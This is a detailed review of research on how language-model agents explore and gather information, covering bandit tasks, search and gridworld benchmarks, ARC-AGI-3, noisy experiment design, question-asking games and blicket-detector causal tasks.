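Doubling the temperature halves the differences between the scores. With two options, one that had a 99% probability at temperature 1 has about 91% at temperature 2, and one that had 99.9% still has about 97%. The model chooses its top-scoring option less often, but its existing scores still determine how often it chooses each of the others. UCB's bonus, by contrast, grows for an arm the longer the agent goes without trying it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls temperature sampling the most basic form of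 exploration in language-model training, and notes that it doesn't systematically encourage deeper exploration.

Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of temperature and top-p, a cutoff that discards the least likely outputs. Two used a top-p of 0.5, which nearly always leaves only the more likely of the two valid answers, whatever the temperature, so only the other two combinations tested the effect of randomness. Even at temperature 2 with no cutoff, DeepSeek switched after only about 15% of losses when the planets were equal.

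Gemini's frequent switching at that setting looks more like noise than a search for information. When one planet was better, it switched after 51% of losses, but also after 32% of wins. It chose the better planet in 65% of rounds, down from 98%, and the number of rewarded rounds fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of outputs and could account for at most two lost rewards per run, so most of the loss came from visiting the worse planet.

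Randomness helps a little more in a task with many options, but it has the same limit. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations, or 1.3%, produce anything. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models repeated fewer old combinations, used neglected elements more often and did moderately better. But most of their new combinations produced nothing, and the models became no more likely to choose elements that open up many further combinations, a property the researchers call empowerment. Finding those elements takes some understanding of what they are, which random sampling doesn't provide.

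### Expectations from names and numbers

Austin and colleagues swapped the options' labels to separate the effect of words from the effect of rewards. The labels included ranks such as "Highest", adjectives such as "excellent" and "awful", and names that let a model guess an option's value from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer's fields. Each run lasted ten rounds.

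Adjectives had a weaker effect than ranks. When the adjectives matched the rewards, Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.09 to 0.14 of the maximum. When Austin and colleagues swapped the adjectives of the best and worst arms, its regret rose to 0.29 to 0.34. Field names had a similar effect on Qwen, raising its regret from 0.10 to 0.28, but they raised OLMo-3.1-32B's from 0.01 to 0.97. For comparison, UCB1's regret was 0.15.

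How much the names mattered depended on whether the rewards were positive or negative. The last column below shows the results when every reward was 100 lower, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. The ranges cover three scenarios.

| Model | Swapped adjectives | Swapped ranks | Swapped ranks, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.29–0.34 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.15–0.20 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.51–0.90 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.28–0.42 |
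| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17–0.27 | 0.15–0.18 |

When rewards were negative, Qwen explored almost as well with misleading names as with meaningless ones. Misleading names therefore prevent exploration mainly when the first result also looks acceptable.

The arms' names explain much more of the failure in Qwen than in OLMo. With random strings as names and positive rewards, Qwen tried all three arms in every scenario, but with correct ranks as names it tried only 1.0 to 1.6 on average. OLMo tried only 1.2 to 2.5 arms even when the names were random strings, so something besides the names also limited its exploration.

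The possible causes are unusually easy to tell apart in one of Gemini's reasoning traces, in which it was recommending shirts to a user in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a T-shirt 50. Gemini had not tried the tank top, which would have given 75, and dismissed it as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. One step later, it went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suited the climate. If Gemini had been following the best reward or copying the most frequent action, it would have chosen the T-shirt, and UCB would have tried the tank top. Only an expectation about clothes explains why it chose the flannel shirt. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the regret figures for the clothing task.

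This cause has the clearest origin, since a model almost certainly learned what "highest" or "flannel" means from its training data. Trusting such names is often sensible. It becomes a mistake when the model trusts them so much that it skips even one quick check, or keeps trusting them after the results contradict them.

The effect of the sign is harder to explain. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from text what scale rewards usually have. A simpler possibility is that models treat an untried arm as worth zero. They would then stay with an arm after any positive reward and move on after any negative one, which is roughly how Qwen and OLMo behaved. This would also fit the 25% coverage that Schmied and colleagues found without a chain of thought. Half of their arms had positive means, so with little noise such a model would settle on an arm after trying two of the ten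 on average, and more noise would raise that number somewhat. No one has tested this idea directly. Researchers could do so by telling a model that a typical arm gives 50 and checking whether it moves on after a reward of 25.

### Too little computation before the choice

Pan and colleagues propose that models choose before they have processed everything that matters. In 500 attempts at Little Alchemy 2, people discovered 42 elements on average. Among models from 2024, GPT-4o discovered 35, the larger Llama model 25, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, 177. The gap between o1 and the other models is what one would expect if the others did too little computation.

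Pan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the larger Llama model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into simpler features. The network processes information in a series of layers. The feature that best tracked how little the model had used an element was in layer 2, and the one that best predicted its choice was in layer 1. The feature that best tracked empowerment, or how many possibilities an element opens up, was in layer 72. They conclude that the model may choose an element before it has computed empowerment.

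Their own follow-up test counts against a strict version of this claim. When they switched off the empowerment feature in the late layer, the model relied on empowerment even less, which couldn't happen if it had already finished deciding before that layer. The early features may predict the choice because the choice partly depends on simple counts, which are available early. So the results show that empowerment information appears late and has only a weak influence, but it is still a conjecture that the model decides too early. The success of o1 doesn't settle this, since o1 differed from the other models in its training as well as in how long it reasoned.

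Guiomar and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps models use evidence more than it helps them gather it. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the agent has to name the odd one out at the end. Testing a button earns nothing, so a preference for immediate reward can't explain poor choices of what to test. One model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning when choosing a button to test and only 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer. The choice of tests benefited less despite getting more reasoning, so too little reasoning is unlikely to be the main reason models choose tests poorly.

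Some of the reasoning a model writes may not affect its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers cut off the reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. This could be premature commitment, or the model might have finished the calculation and gone on to check it. Comparing the quality of choices that settled early and late would help distinguish these explanations.

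When Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of UCB's choices, it reached about the same regret as UCB, even when it answered without reasoning. This is the best evidence against a fixed limit on computation in small bandits, because it means a model can do enough computation to explore well if it is trained on examples of how to do so. The failure therefore more likely comes from the text that models learn to imitate than from the amount of computation, at least in bandits. Little Alchemy 2 may be different, because a model also has to work out which untried combinations are promising, not just which ones it has neglected.

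## Do the failures carry over to gridworlds, search tasks and text games?

In a bandit, a pull changes only what the agent knows, and every arm stays available, even one the agent has neglected for fifty rounds. In most tasks people want agents to do, an action also affects what the agent can see and do next. Opening a door reveals a room but takes the agent away from the other doors, and going back uses up moves.

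Exploration is harder in gridworlds, search tasks and text games than in bandits because a useful discovery may lie several steps away, with no reward on the way to it. If reaching it takes ten correct choices in a row between two options, an agent that chooses at random succeeds one time in 1,024. The occasional random step that keeps epsilon-greedy from getting stuck on a worse arm in a bandit is then almost useless. The agent also has to remember where it has been, so it may fail because it lost track rather than because it settled for a good option.

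Failures are harder to interpret too. An agent that never finishes a task may have failed to find something it needed, or found it and never gone back to use it. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating how much reward a perfect decision-maker could have collected from the states the agent discovered. The agent explored too little if that amount is below the best possible reward, and exploited badly if it collected less than that amount.

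### Hills, trees and hidden clauses

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search tasks with a fixed number of queries. The score is the best value found, as a share of the maximum. A poor result therefore uses up a query but doesn't lower the score, so there is less reason to stay with an early success than in a bandit. Each task contains a trap that rewards early commitment.

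In the hill task, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills, with heights from 1 to 5, and one narrow peak with a height of 20. A model that climbs the best low hill and stays there scores about 0.24.

In the tree task, each query also determines which queries are possible next. The model starts at the root of a tree with 772 nodes and can query only the neighbours of nodes it has already seen. Six branches leave the root, and each soon splits into five chains. Three branches are traps. Their first node is worth 2, the next six steps add 1 each, and the value then rises by 1 every four steps for the rest of a chain of about 40 nodes. The other three branches start at 1 but gain 4 with every step, reaching the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node.

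The trap is easier to avoid than it sounds, because by the second node a good branch is worth 5 and a trap only 3. A careful agent needs only 22 queries, 12 to look two nodes into all six branches and 10 to finish a good one. The prompt also states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so a rise of 4 shows that no other branch can rise faster.

In the clause task, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions, or clauses, it has satisfied. Eighty are copies of one clause, which holds only when four particular variables are all correct. Getting three of them right adds nothing to the count, so changing one variable at a time gives no hint of progress. A random setting satisfies the clause one time in 16, so it helps to try very different settings.

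For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a baseline of a few lines of code for each task. On the hill task, the baseline spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and spends the rest near the best point. On the tree, it picks the next node at random but favours nodes whose parent had a high value. On the clause task, it tries random settings for half the budget and then changes one variable at a time in the best of them. These scores are averages over 40 to 100 runs per model, with 48 queries per run. The GPT-5 models ran at minimal reasoning effort.

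| Agent | Hill | Tree | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Baseline | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Since a run stuck on a low hill scores at most 0.24, GPT-5's average of 0.72 on the hill task probably means it found the tall peak in about six runs out of ten. Qwen2.5-7B probably found it in about one run in eight. In the failed runs that JafariRaviz and colleagues plotted, Qwen2.5-7B explored for about six queries and then spent the other 42 near low hills. Spreading all the queries across the range, with no refinement, beat every model.

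On the tree, GPT-5 scored 0.58 with 36 queries. With the same budget, an agent that picked one of the six branches at random and followed it as far as it could would average about 0.67. Small models were not always worse. Qwen3-4B nearly matched the baseline on the tree, despite having the lowest score in the table on the other two tasks. Performance on one kind of search is apparently a poor predictor of performance on another.

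Larger query budgets helped less than they should have. On the tree, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60. GPT-5 improved from 0.58 to 0.77, with most of the gain between 48 and 60 queries. That gain may not come from better choices, because 60 queries are enough to follow a trap to its end and still complete a good branch, while 48 are not. On the hill task, GPT-5's score fell from 0.85 with 36 queries to 0.72 with 48, though that may be due to chance. JafariRaviz and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini over a wider range of budgets, and the baselines improved faster than either model.

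The main results come from a single instance of each task. JafariRaviz and colleagues also ran all the models on one to three further instances per task. GPT-5 usually scored below the baseline on these too, although it beat the baseline once on the clause task (0.83 to 0.74 with 36 queries). They also generated 50 random instances of each task but ran only Qwen2.5-7B on them. It scored 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42 on the hill, tree and clause tasks, against 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the baselines. The evidence for systematic under-exploration is therefore strong for this one small model but weaker for GPT-5, which was also run at its lowest reasoning effort.

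The baselines also had an advantage because their designers knew where the traps were. But the baselines' exact settings mattered little, and a model that used its first dozen queries to compare branches would not have needed to know about the traps. Splitting the same number of queries among separate runs also raised most scores, as one would expect if single runs commit too early.

### Wandering on a partly hidden map

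In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) have models move through a grid, seeing only their current cell and the directions they can go. (This is a different team from the one that tested GPT-4 with importance-weighted records.) Some cells contain subtasks, which may depend on other subtasks. If the agent reaches a subtask before completing its prerequisites, it has to complete them elsewhere and come back. Subtask names are random codes such as "B4KD", so the model can't guess the order from general knowledge.

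A wasted move could be a failure to explore or a failure to exploit. Park and colleagues classify it by what the agent could usefully have done at that moment. They call a subtask pending if the agent knows the subtask's location and has completed its prerequisites.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
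| The final goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Another subtask is pending and no reachable cell is unvisited | Pending subtasks | Exploitation error |
| Another subtask is pending and unvisited cells remain | Either kind | Both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. When there are several destinations, this test is too lenient. An agent walking back and forth between two unvisited cells is always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a score for aimless repetition, which restarts whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a subtask:

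$$S = (|E| - |V| + 1) + \sum_{e}\max(m(e)-2,\,0) + \sum_{v}\max(m(v)-2,\,0)$$

V is the set of cells the agent has visited since its last progress, E is the set of connections it has used between them, and m counts how often it used each one. The first term counts closed loops, and the two sums count every use of a connection or cell beyond the second. With several useful destinations, any move that raises S is an error. For example, if an agent in the middle of a corridor steps up, back, down and back again, the last move is an error because it brings the agent to the middle for the third time. Checking a side passage and turning back once is not an error.

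This method doesn't require knowledge of the best route or access to the model's reasoning. However, it catches only clear waste, so it records no errors for an agent that explores in a foolish order without retracing its steps.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on maps with four to eight subtasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Success fell almost in a straight line as the logarithm of exploration error rose, and that line accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models (R squared = 0.947). Exploitation error accounted for less than 1% (R squared = 0.006).

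The structure of the task makes the first correlation likely, so the correlation isn't strong evidence that exploration is nearly all that matters. An agent can't succeed until it has found the goal and enough of the subtasks that lead to it. A successful run therefore has to keep reaching new cells, and it ends as soon as the agent completes the goal. A lost agent keeps walking until it has made three times as many moves as there are open cells, and many of those moves return to cells it has already visited. Failed runs therefore tend to have high exploration error. Park and colleagues also attribute the correlation to the way the task is built.

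The second correlation is hard to interpret for a related reason. A model that discovers little has few pending subtasks to mishandle, so its low exploitation error may reflect skill or just that it found little to exploit. A fairer test of exploitation would be to give every model a fully explored map and compare how well they finish the task.

The exploration errors here also differ from greediness in a bandit, because the agent earns nothing by revisiting cells. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% when the harness added a summary of what the model had already seen, so poor record-keeping probably explains much of the problem.

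The two models with perfect scores also explored differently in the second half of a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept passing through unvisited cells on its way to the goal, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to stay on known cells, even when a route through new ones was at least as short. Success rates don't show this difference, which could matter if the agent needs the map again later.

Park and colleagues also replaced the random codes with names from cooking, such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta". GPT-4.1's success rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, and its exploration error rose from 0.18 to 0.24. With only four maps, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but meaningful names also helped or misled models in the bandit experiments.

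Agents also fail in this way in more practical work. *Aegis* (2025) classified the failures of agents that used software tools for jobs such as managing files and looking up medical records. Not gathering essential information accounted for 30% of GPT-4.1's failures, 27% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 29% of o3's. For example, agents often mistook which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place.

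### Text games and ARC-AGI-3

Games were among the first places where researchers saw language models do badly over many steps. BALROG, the 2024 benchmark in which models died from eating rotten food, included NetHack because the game demands exploration and long-term planning. LMAct, from the same year, tested whether models could imitate expert play shown in the prompt. Neither benchmark isolates exploration, because a NetHack run can end after a bad plan or a misread screen, and a model that imitates an expert doesn't have to discover much for itself.

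*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured exploration more directly in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from recipes). Agents explored freely without a task and were scored on the share of preset checkpoints they reached. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks with a goal, so training a model to finish tasks can make it explore less.

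The hardest recent test of exploration in games was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim of the game and has to discover both by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so trying things at random lowers it but thinking does not.

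People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. These scores from ARC Prize show that the gap closed within six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

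GPT-6 Astra used too few actions on ARC-AGI-3 for its high score to have come from patient trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. But Astra's best score was 62.7% when the harness let it keep only its own notes between calls, compared with 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning.

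The strongest models of late 2026 can explore an unfamiliar game efficiently, but many cheaper models that people might use as agents still can't. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, disputes whether the games test exploration at all. Liew reports that simple tricks work on all 25 public games. A single blind action was enough in ten, and repeating one action 50 to 200 times was enough in eight. This is a good reason to distrust scores on the public games, but a weaker objection to Astra's results, which come from games that aren't public. The games' designers also checked that random play doesn't get past levels after the introductory one, even over a million steps.

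A more important limit is that the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so trying an action once in a given situation is enough to learn what it does there. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model can cope with the unlucky early results that make bandits hard.

### When a good result may be luck

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) combines a large search space with noisy results in a task that imitates a laboratory looking for a better protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters, each with 20 possible values, which gives 160,000 candidates. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, and each measurement returns the candidate's true value plus random error of about 7%. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true value.

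The agent can use each measurement on a new candidate or on one it has already measured. If it tests only new candidates, it may choose one that got a lucky reading, but repeating measurements to guard against this leaves fewer for finding something better. The right balance depends on the problem, so Karim and Keon compared the models against simple rules on three sets of candidates. One set was artificial, and the other two used real data on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that models couldn't answer from memory.

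The rule in the table below makes small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The maximum value is 8.76 in both cases.

| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
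| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Claude Opus re-tested candidates far too often. On GB1, DeepSeek measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates in a campaign of 60 measurements. The three models chose well among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured too few. Even when Karim and Keon removed the noise from the artificial task, so that a repeat could only return the same number, the models spent half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests.

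Repeats earn no reward here, so although this resembles a bandit agent repeatedly pulling its favourite arm, the reason can't be the same. A better explanation is that the models ran out of promising candidates. Most strings don't work, and the environment rejects orders for them, but it always accepts a repeat of a working candidate. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, all three models re-tested much less.

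Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on the artificial task. It explored about as well as the simple rule, but in 78% of its campaigns it named a candidate it had measured only once. It lost 0.38 by naming a worse candidate than the best one it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the rule. A model can therefore use too many or too few of its measurements on exploration, and telling this one to explore more would be bad advice.

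The evidence that models re-test too much is stronger than the evidence that they re-test too little. Three models re-tested too much on all three sets of candidates, while one re-tested too little on one set. On the proteins, even Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested more than the best rule did. Little re-testing is needed there because the top candidates in GB1 differ by much more than the measurement error, so one reading usually puts them in the right order. In the artificial set, the top candidates are nearly tied, so re-testing helps.

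The gaps on the artificial task are also modest. All the agents started from a candidate worth 6.87, and the models achieved 40–47% of the possible improvement, compared with 53% for the simple rule. Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which worked best on each set, an advantage the models didn't have. But this advantage can't explain how poor DeepSeek's final picks were on GB1.

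GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and did at least as well as the simple rule on GB1. On the artificial task, it re-tested nearly twice as often as the rule and made a worse final pick, mainly because it never measured the better candidates. It had no tools there and no memory beyond the record in its prompt, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, this is a reason not to assume that a model that explores well when results are certain will also explore well when they are noisy.

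## Can models ask good questions and design good tests?

In question-asking games and simulated experiments, questions and tests serve only to gain information, so collecting reward can't explain an agent's poor exploration. The agent may choose uninformative questions or tests, draw the wrong conclusions from the results, or stop at the wrong time. Models from 2024 and early 2025 did all three. GPT-5 has largely overcome the first two faults in small games, but some 2026 models still ask poor questions, and there is much less evidence about whether models stop at the right time.

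### Measuring a question in bits

The usual measure of a question is its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the hidden truth, averaged over the possible answers. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the truth fully determines the answer to a yes/no question, and p is the probability of "yes", the expected gain is

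$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, so the questioner needs 4 bits of information. A question that splits them 8 to 8 always yields 1 bit. A question that names a single answer yields all 4 bits if that answer is correct, which happens one time in 16. Otherwise it rules out only that answer and yields about 0.09 bits, so the average is 4 × 1/16 + 0.09 × 15/16, or about 0.34 bits. Asking about one answer at a time takes 8.4 questions on average, while four even splits always suffice. *Game of Thought* (2026), which studies an adversarial form of Twenty Questions, notes that no strategy does better than even splits in the worst case.

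Many questions have answers that are uncertain even to someone who knows the truth. The general formula subtracts that uncertainty:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{answer}) - E[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{truth})],$$

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of guessing a famous person by asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict, but it would be nearly as hard to predict if the questioner knew who the person was, so the question teaches almost nothing.

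Unlike the value of information, expected information gain counts every bit about the hidden truth equally, even one that couldn't change a decision.

### Choosing the question

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, on identifying one of N Wikipedia abstracts with only as many questions as perfect halving would take. Two of the models opened with questions that covered about a fifth of the candidates instead of half, whatever the size of the set. They lost about a quarter of a bit of information per round as a result. With 64 candidates and six questions, a loss of that size in every round would typically leave about three candidates at the end.

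With 16 candidates, five of the six models began by asking whether the subject was an individual person. Such natural categories rarely split a larger set evenly, so some models switched to asking about the first letter of the subject's name. Only the models that used these alphabetical splits gained a full bit per question. The method is inelegant but right for this task, and the other models could have used it too.

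Models also tend to ask less informative questions as a game goes on. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a model asks about an object's physical properties to work out what the object can be used for. Early questions about material and shape were useful, though well short of ideal. After the fifth turn, the information gained from each question fell towards zero, but the models kept asking and were still unsure when they had to guess. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) also found that gains fell as the candidates narrowed, and that models with stronger reasoning gained more, especially early on. Some decline is unavoidable, since a questioner that has found the answer has nothing left to learn, but the decline in *AFFORDANCE20Q* is more clearly a fault because the models hadn't found the answer.

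*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison with people. The researchers adapted the board game Battleship so that a "captain" looks for four ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner up to 15 yes/no questions. The researchers calculated each question's expected information gain by checking it against many possible boards. They assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, which limits the gain to 0.531 bits per question. The last column combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

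| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that teach nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |

GPT-5's questions achieved 89% of the possible gain, compared with 66% for people and 46% for Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model that doesn't reason at length. Nearly one in five of Llama's questions had an answer that already followed from what it had been told.

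### Using the answers

Poor questions explain little of Llama's low score. Its questions yielded about 3.6 bits of information per game and GPT-5's about 3.8 (bits per question times the number of questions), but Llama scored half as high as GPT-5. A simple program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to hold a ship scored 0.61.

Grand and colleagues tested the two skills separately by having programs take over parts of the captain's job. For questions, the model proposed several and a program chose the one with the highest expected gain, a method the same team had introduced in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024). For shots, a program tracked which boards still fitted the answers and fired at the square most likely to be a hit. The targeting scores are the results with this second program.

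| Model | Alone | Computed questions | Computed shots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Better questions nearly doubled Llama's information gain per question, to 0.469 bits, but barely changed its score. Choosing its shots by computation almost doubled its score, even when Llama still asked its own mediocre questions. The weaker models' larger fault was therefore failing to turn answers into good shots. Neither kind of help significantly improved GPT-5's play, so it apparently had neither fault in this game.

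With a third program to decide when to ask and when to fire, Llama beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. But the programs needed code the researchers had written to generate possible boards, and most practical problems don't come with such a generator.

BED-LLM gets round this by having the language model generate the possibilities. At each turn of Twenty Questions, the model lists varied guesses at the hidden answer, and the method discards any that don't fit every earlier reply. The model then proposes questions and estimates how each remaining guess would answer them, and the method asks the question with the highest expected gain. Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, the strongest being GPT-4o, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. These are success rates after 20 questions, averaged over the models and the three sets.

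| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Model asks its own questions | 30% |
| Model reasons before each question | 40% |
| BED-LLM, but the model judges which question is best | 39% |
| BED-LLM without throwing out inconsistent guesses | 27% |
| Full BED-LLM | 71% |

The third row isolates the choice of question. When the model judged for itself which question was best, it did 32 percentage points worse than the full method, despite having the same candidate questions and the same filtered guesses. The fourth row shows the effect of failing to update. Without the filter, models often produced guesses that contradicted earlier answers, and they became confident in a few guesses too soon, which made the method worse than simply letting the model play. The two faults aren't fully separate here, because a calculation based on bad guesses also picks bad questions.

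Newer agents that search for documents show a related updating problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents given a wrong hypothesis at the start with agents given none. In one pair, both agents opened the document containing the counter-evidence but gave different answers. The order of the first evidence also seemed to affect final answers more when agents searched for themselves than when they received everything at once.

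### Which objects switch on the machine?

Experiments on cause and effect often use the "blicket detector", a machine that psychologists built to study how children learn causes. Some objects, called blickets, switch the machine on. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together. The agent tries combinations of objects and then says which ones are blickets.

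The AND and OR rules are mirror images, though AND seems harder. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. Under the OR rule, testing each object alone identifies them in four tests. Under the AND rule, the machine stays off in all four of those tests, which leaves 11 possible sets of blickets: six pairs, four triples and all four objects. Testing three objects at a time, with a different one left out each time, identifies the blickets in four tests under the AND rule but leaves 11 possibilities under the OR rule. An agent that finds AND much harder therefore prefers one kind of test or explanation.

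In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this preference in nearly all the models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The harder version had eight objects, two of them blickets, and the agent could make up to 32 moves, each putting one object on the machine or taking one off. Eight objects and two rules give 512 possible explanations. A program that always chose the move with the highest expected gain found the right explanation every time, and needed slightly fewer moves under AND (12.7 on average) than under OR (14.6).

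When GPT-4o stopped exploring, its results left only one or two possible explanations on average under OR but about 40 under AND. DeepSeek-R1 left about 65 under AND, no better than an agent that moved objects at random. In one failed run, R1 added objects until the seventh switched the machine on. It removed that object and put it back, then concluded that the seventh object was the only blicket. R1 could have checked this by testing the object alone. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini ruled out explanations more slowly under AND at higher reasoning effort.

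GX-Chen and colleagues tested updating separately by giving the models the program's complete set of results. All of them did better under AND, so poor tests had been part of the problem. But only R1 came close to perfect accuracy, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o said that an object had switched on the machine by itself when it hadn't.

Adults share the preference for OR explanations, but four-year-olds mostly don't. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models picked it up from text written by adults. To correct it, they had the model list many different explanations, treat them as equally likely and choose tests to eliminate them. With enough explanations on the list, the gap between the rules disappeared. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the detector and found that models improved when told to try tests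 opposite to their last one, at least if they could reason first.

Newer models do much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 102 adults and six models a version with four objects, two of which were blickets. A solution had to name the blickets and the rule.

| Agent | Solved, AND | Solved, OR | Tests per solved AND run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
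| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek, chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally fall short of the best human explorers under AND. But they selected those people for having perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 solved 92% of the AND problems, compared with 67% for the average adult. The exact gap is uncertain because the 24 runs used only six different arrangements, but GPT-5 clearly doesn't have the severe problem with AND that the smaller and older models have.

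Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, found the same contrast between simple and combined causes. In their first task, a model chose among objects of different colours and shapes to find one that gave a reward, with only as many steps as an ideal searcher could need. When a single feature such as "blue" earned the reward, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 chose almost ideally. When the reward required two features, such as "blue" and "cube", Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to ideal, but most models got much worse, and GPT-4o did no better than random once there were more than seven colours.

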